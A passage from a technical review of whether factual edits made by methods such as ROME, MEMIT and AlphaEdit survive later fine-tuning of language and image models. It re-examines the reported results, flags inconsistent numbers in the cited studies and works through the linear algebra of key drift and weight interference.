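Unlike the other tasks, the CounterFact task also trains the model to give true answers to the kind of prompt that the edits make it answer falsely. This might push the model towards true answers in general, which would explain the losses for MALMEN and single-layer fine-tuning. It wouldn't explain why ROME edits didn't suffer similar losses.

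To test directly whether format matters, one could rewrite the 3,000 CounterFact facts as paragraphs of ordinary prose and train ROME-edited models on each version for the same number of updates. If the edits survived training on the short sentences but not on the prose, format would be the likely cause. Without such a test, it remains unclear why ROME edits survived training on this one dataset so well.

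### Early and late layers

MALMEN's good results on the other three tasks are difficult to interpret because MALMEN edited the end of the network and ROME edited a layer near the beginning. Wen and Zhang chose late layers for MALMEN because its edits succeeded more often there. They report no MALMEN edits in early layers and no ROME edits in late ones. MALMEN edits may last longer because of how MALMEN computes them, or because later training disturbs the last six layers less. (In a separate experiment, Wen and Zhang found that training did less damage to an edit when it changed only layers further from the edited one.)

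Single-layer fine-tuning also edited an early layer, layer 1, yet in Llama 3 8B its edits survived much more often than ROME's. In an appendix experiment, moving either method's edit among the early layers of GPT-2 XL made little difference to retention after instruction tuning. The gap between these two editors therefore probably comes from the methods themselves. The gap between MALMEN and the other two could come from the method, the layers or both.

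### How "Apple" gave way to "Intel"

Retention rates at the end of training don't show how fast an edit disappears. For that, Wen and Zhang recorded the model's three most probable next tokens at several points while a ROME-edited GPT-2 XL trained on Common Crawl. This is the record for "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by":

| Stage | Most probable | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 0.258 | Nokia 0.201 | the 0.107 |
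| After the edit | Apple 0.992 | Nokia 0.004 | Google 0.001 |
| 0.4 passes | Apple 0.297 | Intel 0.179 | Nokia 0.004 |
| 0.8 passes | Intel 0.183 | Apple 0.126 | IBM 0.056 |
| 1.2 passes | Intel 0.170 | Nokia 0.051 | Apple 0.049 |
| 1.6 passes | Intel 0.254 | Nokia 0.210 | Google 0.106 |
| 2 passes | Intel 0.247 | Nokia 0.147 | Google 0.08 |

"Apple" lost most of its probability within the first 94 updates and stopped being the most likely answer between updates 94 and 188. By 1.6 passes, at about 234 updates per pass, it had left the top three. "Microsoft", whose probability fell below 0.001 after the edit, never returned to the top three.

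This one edit shows that a probability of 0.992 right after editing doesn't guarantee that an edit will last. It also shows that an edit can disappear without any training text that contradicts it, since Wen and Zhang had filtered such texts out, and that losing an edit doesn't necessarily bring back the original answer.

It is much weaker evidence about the shape of decay. The decline in the probability of "Apple" looks fairly regular, with the probability falling by a factor of 3.3 in the first interval, then by 2.4, then by 2.6. But the odds, meaning the probability of "Apple" divided by the probability of everything else, start at 124 to 1 and fall by a factor of nearly 300 in the first interval, then by about 2.9 and 2.8. Measured this way, the decline is sudden at first and then much slower. The odds are closer to what training acts on, because a model computes a raw score for each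 token before converting the scores into probabilities, and differences between scores correspond to ratios of probabilities.

There is no checkpoint before 0.4 passes, so the collapse could have taken ten updates or ninety. After 1.2 passes, the probability of "Apple" may have levelled off or kept falling, since we know only that it was no higher than that of the third-ranked token. Wen and Zhang write that the ranking of the top three tokens stabilises after one pass, but in their figures the third token is still changing between 1.2 and 1.6 passes.

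The probability of 0.004 recorded for "Nokia" at 0.4 passes looks like a misprint. "Nokia" is listed as the third most probable token, and the top three, "Apple", "Intel" and "Nokia", together account for 0.48 of the probability. If 0.004 is correct, the remaining 0.52 must be spread over at least 130 tokens, none of them more probable than "Nokia". That is possible, but at the next checkpoint the third token has a probability of 0.056.

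The example is also a little odd, because "Microsoft" originally led "Nokia" by only 0.057, short of the 0.1 lead that Wen and Zhang required of their 50 edited facts. A fact the model was less confident about might behave differently from the rest of the sample. For example, it might be less likely to return to its original answer, because another answer was close behind before the edit.

There is also no matching record for an unedited model trained on the same text. That model might have drifted towards "Intel" too, because the filtered web text mentions Intel often and never mentions Microsoft. In that case, the answer "Intel" would mostly reflect the training data rather than the edit. If the unedited model had kept answering "Microsoft", the edit would more likely explain the unusual replacement.

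### The average over fifty edits

Wen and Zhang also tracked all 50 ROME edits during training on web text. They sorted the model's first output token into four categories: the target object, the original object, a related term and anything else. A related term is the same kind of thing as the correct answer but changes the meaning of the sentence, such as "violin" instead of "piano" or "Brazil" instead of "France".

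Averaged over the 50 edits, the probability of the target object started above 99%, dropped quickly and then levelled off. The probability of related terms rose quickly and then levelled off, while that of the original objects stayed low throughout. The Windows Mobile case therefore seems fairly typical of ROME edits under this kind of training, both in how quickly the target faded at first and in what replaced it.

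Averages can still mislead about individual edits. If every edit vanished abruptly but at a different moment, the average would decline smoothly. The level at which the curve settles is also ambiguous. An average of 40% could mean that every target object has a probability near 40%, or that 40% of the edits are fully intact and the rest are gone. Plotting the 50 curves separately would distinguish these possibilities.

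These curves cover one editor and one training dataset, so we can't use them to estimate how fast MALMEN edits decay or how fast edits decay under instruction tuning. Cheng and colleagues cover many more combinations of model, editor and training method but measure only the total loss.

### Why the original answer stays away

Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old knowledge, since the original objects rarely returned. Their filter may also have contributed to this result, because it removed only the true answer and not competing answers. In the Windows Mobile case, training could directly raise the probability of "Intel", "Nokia" or "Google", but "Microsoft" started with a probability near zero, and no training text could raise it.

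The filter is probably not the whole explanation, because it also covered the pretrained facts, and the models still answered most of those correctly after training. A true answer can evidently remain the most probable one without support from the training data if it starts out that way. This doesn't show whether a true answer can recover from a probability below 0.001 without that support.

The form of a ROME edit is another reason to expect a related term, rather than the original answer, when the edit fades. ROME changes the output matrix so that the subject's key returns a new value instead of the old one. To bring back "Microsoft" at that point in the network, training would have to restore something close to the old value, and training on unrelated text does not specifically push the weights toward it. If training only disturbs the new value, the model loses the signal for "Apple" but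 still has the rest of the prompt, in which "was developed by" follows the name of an operating system and so suggests a technology company. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on faded edits.

There is also evidence that the old fact is still in the model after an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All*, a 2026 paper on hidden facts after editing, tests whether different ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same weights by training one binary mask to undo edits in general. The mask keeps some entries of the edited weights and switches off others. It reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of edits it had not been trained on. Because it also worked on these new edits, editing probably suppresses old answers more than it deletes them, and ROME's "erasing" seems shallower than Wen and Zhang suppose. But fine-tuning on web text is very different from training a mask to undo edits,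 and has no particular tendency to find the right weights to switch off.

### When the old answer does return

The original answer sometimes comes back. Cheng and colleagues examined individual edits by hand and gave three examples of erased edits, shown here with the Windows Mobile case.

| Prompt | Original answer | After the edit | After fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by | Microsoft | Apple | Intel | Wen and Zhang |
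| Laurent Cars was employed in | Paris | Philadelphia | London | Cheng and colleagues |
| Savdhaan India @ 11, formulated in | India | Poland | India | Cheng and colleagues |
| Which family does Ramalinaceae belong to? | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae | Cheng and colleagues |

Like the Windows Mobile edit, the edit about Laurent Cars, a French engraver, decayed from the target to another member of the same category. Of the four edits, only the one about Savdhaan India, an Indian television programme, reverted.

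The Ramalinaceae edit is different because it corrected a mistake. Ramalinaceae are lichens in the order Lecanorales, but the model originally placed them in Lamiales, an order of flowering plants. After fine-tuning, the model gave neither order and instead repeated the name in the question. Checking only for the return of "Lamiales" would have missed that the correction was lost.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model which loses an edit often outputs a more common word of a similar kind instead. They connect this with their examples of edits that survived, whose targets were common words ("English", "Islam" and "piano") rather than rare ones like "Lecanorales".

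Word frequency fits some of these cases better than others. "London" is surely more common than "Philadelphia", but "Poland" and "Philadelphia" are fairly common too, and both edits disappeared. "Intel" isn't obviously more common than "Apple". The surviving examples also differ from the erased ones in the number of plausible answers. A question about someone's native language has a few dozen likely answers, while a question about where someone worked has thousands, so a weakened edit about a workplace has more competitors.

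In two of the three examples from Cheng and colleagues, the new answer is already in the prompt. "India" is part of the programme's title, and "Ramalinaceae" is the subject of the question. Copying a word from the prompt would explain both answers without invoking frequency. It would also make the return to "India" weak evidence that the model had recovered the original fact.

Hand-picked examples can't show how often reversion happens. The training data may also contribute to reversion, since Cheng and colleagues don't describe filtering out the true answers. To measure the reversion rate, researchers would need to count how many lost edits return to the model's original answer. To test the effect of the data, they would need to repeat the training with and without texts that mention that answer.

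## How does survival vary by editing method, model and fine-tuning method?

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They used MEMIT or AlphaEdit to write 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from zsRE or CounterFact into copies of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the copies with LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning. They also tested MEND as an editing method in a smaller set of runs. The version for KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, reports 254 configurations. The earlier manuscript, *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), reports 232 in its abstract and 216 in its text.

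The training data is 170,000 commonsense questions from eight collections, seven with multiple-choice answers and one with yes-or-no answers. With 64 questions per update and two or three passes through the data, each model received roughly 5,300 to 8,000 updates, far more than in Wen and Zhang's experiments on GPT-2 XL, where a pass took about 12 to 391 updates.

Cheng and colleagues also planned to include an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, but they dropped it because the edits didn't take hold. They tried MEMIT with three choices of layers. With 100 zsRE edits, the best choice scored 31.19%, compared with 24.69% for the unedited model, and with 10,000 edits none scored above 4%. But two of the choices reached 97% with 100 CounterFact edits, so the researchers could have tested survival on that dataset.

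### Scores before and after training

The table gives edit success on zsRE for 100 and 10,000 edits. The rows without edits show how the same training affects an unedited model. An asterisk marks a score that duplicates another configuration's or conflicts with another result.

| Model and editor | Edits | Before training | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 23.47 | 23.42 | 22.50 | 22.67 |
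| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100 | 99.07 | 88.79 | 89.87 | 97.95 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 96.93 | 66.52 | 67.83 | 89.38 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 100 | 99.33 | 84.74* | 99.33* | 98.50 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 89.81 | 49.97 | 23.64* | 74.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 32.80 | 32.74 | 32.87 | 18.04 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 100 | 80.00 | 58.37 | 58.39 | 81.16 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.61 | 20.34 | 20.65 | 63.39 |
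| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 100 | 97.18 | 67.80 | 76.72 | 18.04* |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 62.34 | 25.80 | 27.47 | 22.09 |
| Llama 2, unedited | 0 | 45.61 | 46.92 | 42.30 | 22.67* |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 100 | 86.03 | 76.30 | 72.00 | 22.67 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 10,000 | 48.62 | 48.64 | 48.23 | 14.00 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 100 | 93.33 | 57.96 | 93.33* | 21.83 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 84.31 | 46.03 | 45.38 | 24.44 |

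Fine-tuning usually erodes edits. In 54 before-and-after comparisons for these three models on zsRE, including the runs with 1,000 edits, the score fell in 48, rose in four and stayed exactly the same in two. The two unchanged scores were probably measured before fine-tuning. The scores for paraphrases and unrelated questions in those runs also match their values before fine-tuning to the second decimal, and thousands of updates are unlikely to leave all three measures unchanged.

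### Is full fine-tuning the most destructive?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning erodes edits more than LoRA or DoRA does. They report an average relative loss of 38.10% for full fine-tuning, compared with 28.71% for LoRA and 29.88% for DoRA. But the average for full fine-tuning combines losses and gains. With 100 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning lowers Llama 2's score from 86.03% to 22.67%, while GPT-J loses about one point and GPT-2 XL gains about one. The next table gives average relative losses recalculated from the raw scores.

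| zsRE configurations | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 30.5% | 28.7% | 38.1% |
| Llama 2 (6) | 25.0% | 19.7% | 74.4% |
| AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL (3) | 43.4% | 39.3% | 73.1% |
| The other 9 | 29.9% | 31.2% | 2.3% |

In half of the configurations, full fine-tuning removed almost nothing, and LoRA and DoRA removed about 30%. The high overall average comes from Llama 2 and from AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, and there are reasons to doubt that either result is specific to edits.

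Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged Llama 2's factual knowledge in general. On CounterFact, an unedited Llama 2 prefers the true object for 91.36% of the neighbourhood prompts. After full fine-tuning the unedited copy does so for 50.00%, and it prefers the false object on 45.00% of the edit prompts. Those are nearly the scores of a model that chooses between the two objects at random. The edited copies end up in almost the same place. They lost their edits, but a copy without edits lost its pretrained facts too. (The zsRE row for the unedited, fully fine-tuned Llama 2 can't confirm this, because all three of its scores are identical to GPT-J's.)

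Cheng and colleagues argue that general forgetting did not cause the losses, since the edited and fine-tuned models do about as well on the commonsense questions as models that were only fine-tuned. But the models trained on those questions, so good scores on them don't show whether a model retains facts such as the location of Gazi University.

The AlphaEdit results on GPT-2 XL have a different problem, which is that some scores are identical when they should differ. With 100 zsRE edits, the fully fine-tuned model has an edit success of 18.04%, a paraphrase score of 17.57% and a score on unrelated questions of 24.64%. The fully fine-tuned model without any edits has the same three scores. On CounterFact, the runs with 1,000 and 10,000 edits also have the same scores as each other (21.92%, 24.66% and 78.20%), although they cover different numbers of facts. These are close to the scores that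 Meng and colleagues reported for the original GPT-2 XL. Complete reversion of the edits could explain scores near the baseline, but not identical ones. More likely, Cheng and colleagues trained or tested a copy of the model that had never been edited.

Full fine-tuning may also have done little damage to GPT-J's edits because it taught the model less. An unedited GPT-J answered 37% of the commonsense questions correctly after full fine-tuning, compared with 64% after LoRA and 68% after DoRA. It is therefore unclear whether full fine-tuning would still preserve edits if it taught GPT-J as much as LoRA did.

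However, fine-tuning can erode edits even when the model learns little from it. GPT-2 XL never really learned the task with any of the three fine-tuning methods. After LoRA, it did no better than guessing, scoring 24.8% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and 49.6% on WinoGrande, which has two. The same LoRA training still lowered its MEMIT scores by between 27% and 68%.

### LoRA and DoRA

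Cheng and colleagues report that DoRA removes edits slightly better than LoRA, but the two column headings in their table of relative losses are swapped. With 100 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, for example, the raw scores give a loss of 10.38% for LoRA and 9.29% for DoRA, and the table reverses these. After correcting the headings and two wrong entries for LoRA, LoRA removes slightly more, with a loss of 30.5% against 28.7% for DoRA.

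That small difference isn't reliable either. DoRA's average includes the two suspicious zero losses and one suspiciously large loss, all with AlphaEdit. With MEMIT alone, DoRA and LoRA both average a 24% loss. The ability to rescale each column of a weight matrix, which distinguishes DoRA from LoRA, made no measurable difference to the MEMIT edits.

Cheng and colleagues also report significance tests that compare scores before and after training with each method. The p-values are about 0.00003 for DoRA, 0.00004 for LoRA and 0.009 for full fine-tuning. These results support the claim that training lowers edit success. Cheng and colleagues also take them as evidence that the choice of method matters, but the tests don't show whether one method lowers edit success more than another, because none of them compares methods directly.

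### AlphaEdit and MEMIT

The study also concludes that AlphaEdit edits decay more than MEMIT edits, most clearly on Llama 2. With 100 zsRE edits, LoRA fine-tuning lowers MEMIT's score from 86.03% to 76.30% and AlphaEdit's from 93.33% to 57.96%. On CounterFact, MEMIT's score falls from 100% to 94% and AlphaEdit's from 100% to 66%.

Unedited Llama 2 already scores 45.61% on zsRE, so scores after larger numbers of edits need to be compared with that baseline. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, fine-tuning lowers the score from 93.23% to 50.45%, a relative loss of 46%. But an unedited copy scores 46.92% after the same training, so the edited model's advantage shrinks from 47.6 points to 3.5, a loss of over 90% of what the edits had added.

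MEMIT seems far more durable with this many edits only because the edits had barely raised its score before fine-tuning. With 1,000 edits, it scored 51.38% before any fine-tuning, less than six points above the unedited model. With 10,000 edits, it scored 48.62% before LoRA training and 48.64% after. If most of the edits failed to begin with, a stable score can't show whether successful edits survive fine-tuning.

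On the other two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, AlphaEdit is not consistently more fragile than MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, LoRA removes 27%, 44% and 68% of MEMIT's zsRE score as the number of edits rises from 100 to 10,000, compared with 30%, 41% and 59% of AlphaEdit's. On GPT-J with 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT's score falls from 99.10% to 94.34% after LoRA, while AlphaEdit's rises from 98.87% to 99.16%. With 10,000 zsRE edits on GPT-J, AlphaEdit loses 44% of its score and MEMIT loses 31%. AlphaEdit is therefore probably more fragile than MEMIT on Llama 2, but the evidence that this holds across models is mixed.

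The MEND results add little. After DoRA training, MEND's zsRE scores fall by between 17.4 and 18.7 points on all four models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1, with either 1,000 or 10,000 edits. Scores for MEMIT and AlphaEdit vary far more. On CounterFact, MEND scores below 1% even before fine-tuning, although unedited models score between about 11% and 20% on the usual test. Cheng and colleagues must have scored MEND differently, or MEND's edits made the false objects less likely.

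### How many edits a model carries

Losses usually grow with the number of edits. For MEMIT on GPT-J, the relative loss under LoRA rises from 10% with 100 edits to 15% with 1,000 and 31% with 10,000. Under full fine-tuning, it rises from 1% with 100 edits to 8% with 10,000. The pattern is weaker on CounterFact, where MEMIT on GPT-J loses nothing under LoRA with 100 edits, one point with 1,000 and almost five points with 10,000.

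Llama 2 is the exception, since its AlphaEdit losses on zsRE stop growing at about 45% and its MEMIT losses under LoRA shrink. Both happen because the unedited model already scores high. Once the edited model's score has fallen back to that level, further damage to the edits hardly lowers it.

The experiment doesn't separate two possible reasons why larger sets of edits usually survive fine-tuning less well. The edits may be more fragile because they share the same few matrices and interfere with one another. They may also start out weaker, with the target object ahead by a smaller margin, so that a smaller disturbance could undo them. Some weakening occurs even without fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit falls from 97.18% with 100 zsRE edits to 62.34% with 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's performance holds up to 3,000 edits and declines after about 5,000. One could separate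 the two explanations by taking edits with the same initial margin from small and large sets and comparing how many survive.

### Does model size matter?

Cheng and colleagues write that edits in larger models are more robust, but the average relative loss in their main tables doesn't consistently fall as model size increases. It is 40.84% for GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters), 15.93% for GPT-J (6.1 billion) and 39.92% for Llama 2 (6.7 billion). The results fit the claim somewhat better when full fine-tuning is left out. Under LoRA, the average loss is 45% for GPT-2 XL and 22% and 25% for the two larger models. However, this compares only one small model with two larger ones, and the models also differ in design and training data.

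Llama 3.1 8B is the largest model Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned, but their 2025 manuscript's scores for it can't be raw measurements. One score is negative, an edit success of −2.31% for the unedited model on CounterFact after DoRA training. Of the 36 scores for edited copies after LoRA training, 35 end in .12. After full fine-tuning, all 18 MEMIT scores end in .01 and all 18 AlphaEdit scores end in .77. A CounterFact score of 92.12% is also impossible with 100 pass-or-fail edits. These scores shouldn't count as evidence about larger or newer models until Cheng and colleagues explain them.

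### Why some edits appear only after training

A score can rise after fine-tuning because some edits that failed at first begin to work. These are called emergent edits. The clearest rises are for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL under full fine-tuning, where the zsRE score goes from 77.85% to 81.22% with 1,000 edits. More edits could emerge on GPT-2 XL than on GPT-J, because its MEMIT scores were 20 to 37 percentage points below 100% before fine-tuning, while nearly every edit on GPT-J already worked. Some of the rise may come from partial credit for longer answers, so it can't be used to count emergent edits.

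Cheng and colleagues suspect that other edits in the same batch were blocking the emergent edits. A simpler possibility is that the target answer was only slightly less probable than the model's top answer. If "French" is just behind "Russian" after the edit, a random disturbance has a fair chance of reversing their order, just as it can undo an edit that barely succeeded. Writing each emergent edit alone into a fresh model could distinguish these explanations, because an edit that had been blocked by another should then work immediately.

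A third explanation is that thousands of multiple-choice questions may have taught the model to give the kind of answer a prompt calls for. In one of their examples, the edited model completed "Mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "United States", which isn't a language, but after fine-tuning it gave the target, "English". The same prompt and target also appear among their stable edits, so the outcome must depend on the configuration as well as the fact.

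This matters for the paper's suggestion that frequent target words survive better. The emergent edits also have frequent targets, "English" and "French", while the edits that never worked include "Poshtdarband RD" (a rural district in Iran), "12 May 1977" and "soprano". Word frequency could plausibly help, because a common word starts with a higher probability in many contexts and so may need less support from the edit.

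But the examples also differ in how they were scored. Both emergent edits and two of the three stable ones come from CounterFact, where the target only has to be more probable than the original object. All three edits that never worked come from zsRE, where the model has to produce the answer. Rare names and dates also tend to span several tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. And on CounterFact, a common target can be more probable than a rare original object even without an edit. A proper test would use one benchmark, count how often each target word occurs in a large body of text, and compare survival among targets with the same number of tokens and the same probability before editing.

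### Numbers that contradict one another

GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE has an EFR of zero after DoRA training, which is implausible given that its score drops by 66.17 points. The final score, 23.64%, is about what an unedited GPT-J gets, so it may come from a copy without edits. Otherwise the EFR is wrong.

EFR has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Emergent edits can only come from edits that failed before training, so

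EFR ≤ relative loss of ES + (edits that failed before) / (edits that worked before).

With 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, LoRA fine-tuning lowers GPT-J's score from 99.10% to 94.34%, a relative loss of 4.8%. The EFR must be at least that large, and it can't exceed 5.7% because under 1% of the edits had failed before training, but the reported value is 22.39%. With 100 edits, the score is 100% before and after LoRA training, so no edit can have flipped, but the reported EFR is 3.00%. Only two of the 18 CounterFact values for GPT-J satisfy both limits, and in both cases nothing changed.

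Cheng and colleagues may have used a stricter test for EFR than for edit success, perhaps requiring the target to be the model's top answer. If so, many of the high CounterFact scores after training would include edits that a user would no longer see in the model's answers. That would be an important result, but their definition of EFR doesn't describe a stricter test.

Other errors are easier to correct:

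- The main table gives Llama 2 with 1,000 MEMIT edits the same four scores on CounterFact as on zsRE: 51.38%, 46.52%, 46.00% and 10.22%. The appendix has separate CounterFact scores of 100%, 94.00%, 94.50% and 47.60%, which fit better with the neighbouring rows.
- For GPT-J with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the table of relative losses has −0.02% for LoRA and 16.91% for full fine-tuning. The raw scores give 14.67% and 0.33%.
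- For Llama 2 with 10,000 MEMIT edits and LoRA, the same table has a loss of 3.66%, but the raw score rises by 0.02 points.
- In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained only some of Llama 2's layers. The CounterFact baseline of exactly 20% that they list there is GPT-2 XL's. Llama 2's own baseline in the appendix is 11.37%.

Despite these problems, the finding that LoRA and DoRA often remove edits holds for both editing methods on all three older models, and it doesn't depend on the doubtful entries. The finer rankings of methods and models are much less certain.

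### Related studies from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the edit-then-fine-tune comparison in 2026, but three studies cover related questions. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's high success rate immediately after editing, reaching 99.5% on GPT-2 XL and 99.8% on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact edits. They also found that AlphaEdit's advantage doesn't carry over evenly to newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, so the DeepSeek failure may not be unusual.

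*ForgetBench* (2026) tracks how well individual edits survive later edits, but not later fine-tuning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses LoRA and full fine-tuning to teach a model one fact after another. After learning twenty more facts, the model no longer gave some earlier ones as answers, though its probabilities still contained traces of them. Forgetting depended more on the training data for the later facts than on the training data for the original fact. Both findings concern facts learned through fine-tuning and may not hold for facts that an editing method wrote into the weights.

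### Edits in image generators

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested whether edits survive fine-tuning in text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, guided by a written prompt. They edited three of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, and then fine-tuned them. For most of the training they used 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto. Zhixue Zhao is an author of both this study and the one by Cheng and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.

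The experiments used two editors, ReFACT and UCE (Unified Concept Editing). ReFACT changes the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into vectors, so that "the Prince of Wales", for example, produces a picture of William instead of Charles. UCE changes attention matrices to reduce gender stereotypes or remove unsafe content. The fine-tuning methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA, DoRA and DreamBooth, which teaches a model a particular object or pet from a few photographs.

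He and colleagues conclude that edits generally fail to persist and that DoRA erases them most aggressively. Their results on gender stereotypes don't support the claim about DoRA. They measured how far fine-tuning an edited model shifted the gender balance of its generated pictures for six professions. The average shift was 0.115 for full fine-tuning, DoRA and LoRA, and 0.057 for DreamBooth. The largest single shift, 0.29 for teachers, came from LoRA.

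Even those shifts may be mostly noise. Each balance is measured from 30 pictures, and two independent sets of 30 from the same evenly balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average. Much of the original edit also survived. Before editing, the six professions were on average 0.29 away from an even balance. The edit reduced this gap to 0.05, and after fine-tuning it was between 0.10 and 0.14.

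The results for unsafe content are clearer in direction but also small. Out of 50 prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 10 unsafe pictures and the edited model produced 2. Fine-tuning the edited model raised the count to 11 with LoRA, 8 with full fine-tuning and 5 with DoRA, so DoRA did the least damage here. Some of the increase may come from changes in what Stable Diffusion's separate filter blocked, rather than from losing the edit. The filter replaces suspect pictures with black ones, and it blocked 7 pictures from the edited model but none after full fine-tuning or DoRA. Pictures it would previously have hidden could count as newly unsafe.

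DoRA removed more of the edits than LoRA in the ReFACT experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With adapters of rank 4, edits to the appearance of objects had a success rate of 84.08% after LoRA and 75.10% after DoRA. At rank 16, the rates were 83.90% and 81.84%. He et al. suspect the optimizer they used for DoRA, which keeps raising the learning rate during training, so the difference may not come from DoRA's design.

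They also recommend UCE over ReFACT for edits that need to last. But they tested the two editors on different tasks, and they report that fine-tuning affected ReFACT's changes to appearance and identity less than UCE's changes to gender balance. The editors also change different parts of the model. ReFACT edits the text encoder, which is the only part they fine-tuned with LoRA and DoRA, while UCE edits the part that generates the image. LoRA and DoRA could therefore override a ReFACT edit directly, but could affect a UCE edit only by changing the vectors that the text encoder passed to the image generator.

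## Why can training on unrelated data disturb an edit?

An edit stores a value under a particular key, and it works only if earlier layers produce that key and later layers turn the value into the intended answer. Further training can therefore weaken an edit even when the training data doesn't involve the edited fact. It can change the edited matrix itself (weight interference), change earlier layers so that the same subject produces a different key (key drift), or change later layers so that the same value leads to a different answer (changed readout).

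### The output of the edited layer

ROME gives the simplest algebra. Write u for C⁻¹k*, so that the edited matrix is W + Λuᵀ. Suppose training adds D to this matrix and moves the subject's key from k* to k'. The edited layer now returns

(W + D)k' + Λuᵀk'.

Before training, the edit contributed Λuᵀk*. Key drift replaces k* with k', which multiplies the edit's contribution by (uᵀk')/(uᵀk*). A ratio of 1 leaves the edit at full strength, 0.5 halves it, and a negative ratio pushes the output away from the target. Weight interference adds Dk', which doesn't depend on Λ or u.

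A made-up example with two-entry vectors shows how these effects combine. Let the layer's output hold a score for the old object and a score for the new one, and let

W = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], C = the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0), v* = (0, 2).

The unedited matrix returns (1, 0) for k*, so the old object leads by 1. The gap to the desired value is Λ = (−1, 2), and after the edit the layer returns (0, 2). Suppose training then turns the key to k' = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length as k*. The original matrix contributes (0.6, 0) and the edit contributes 0.6 × (−1, 2) = (−0.6, 1.2), so the layer returns (0, 1.2). If training also adds D = [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 0]] to the matrix, then Dk' = (0.3, −0.3) and the layer returns (0.3, 0.9).

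| State of the model | Old object | New object | Margin of the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| After the edit | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Key drift only | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight interference only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The margin falls from 2 to 0.6, but the new object still scores higher than the old one, so the edit would pass CounterFact's test. If the rest of the prompt gives a third object a constant score of 1, that object scores below the new object just after the edit (1 against 2) but above it after training (1 against 0.9). A competitor like "Intel" can therefore replace the edited answer even if no training text favours the competitor.

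Training can also undo an edit by changing how later layers use the edited information. Meng and colleagues choose v* by running the rest of the network on trial values, so v* suits the later layers as they were at the time of the edit. They also propose that attention in the higher layers copies the information from the subject to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. If training weakens this copying for the new object alone, cutting its score to a quarter, the score drops from 0.9 to about 0.23. The old object then scores higher, at 0.3, and the model returns to its old answer.

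### How much key drift matters

Even right after an edit, a subject's key rarely matches exactly the one used to compute the edit, because the text before the subject affects its key. Edits that work on rephrased prompts must therefore tolerate some mismatch. Drift from later training threatens an edit when it is large compared with this variation. Neither Wen and Zhang nor Cheng and colleagues report how far the subjects' keys moved, so the size of the drift is unknown.

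The direction of the drift matters as well as its size. In the earlier toy case with C⁻¹, where k* was (1, 1), the update was the gap vector times the row (0.1, 0.9). The edit keeps 95% of its strength if training halves the first entry of the key, but only 55% if training halves the second. Using C⁻¹ to protect old knowledge thus makes the edit depend on a part of the key that may be small.

MEMIT edits several layers, so weight interference in layer 3 of GPT-J also causes key drift in layers 4 to 8, even if training doesn't change those layers.

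### Where the interference comes from

D is not arbitrary, because training builds it out of the training data. Each token's gradient is a column gᵢ, which describes how the loss changes with the layer's output, times a row, which is the token's key kᵢ. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η times these products, so

D = −η Σᵢ gᵢkᵢᵀ, and Dk* = −η Σᵢ gᵢ(kᵢᵀk*).

The sum runs over all tokens in all updates. A training token can change the edited matrix's output for k* only to the extent that its key kᵢ overlaps with k*, as measured by the dot product kᵢᵀk*. If every training key were perpendicular to k*, Dk* would be zero, however long the training lasted. Overlap depends on the model's internal vectors, not on the topic of the text, so removing every mention of Microsoft or Windows from the training data doesn't guarantee a small overlap.

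*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a similar condition for a series of ROME-type edits. A later edit with key k₂ adds a multiple of (C⁻¹k₂)ᵀk₁ to the output for an earlier edit's key k₁. This interference vanishes only if the representations of the two facts are perpendicular, and otherwise it can build up until the model loses both edited and original facts. Unlike gradient descent, ROME weights the overlap by C⁻¹, which discounts the directions that most keys share. In gradient descent, a component common to nearly all keys would therefore let every training token affect every edit slightly, and these small effects can cancel or accumulate over thousands of updates.

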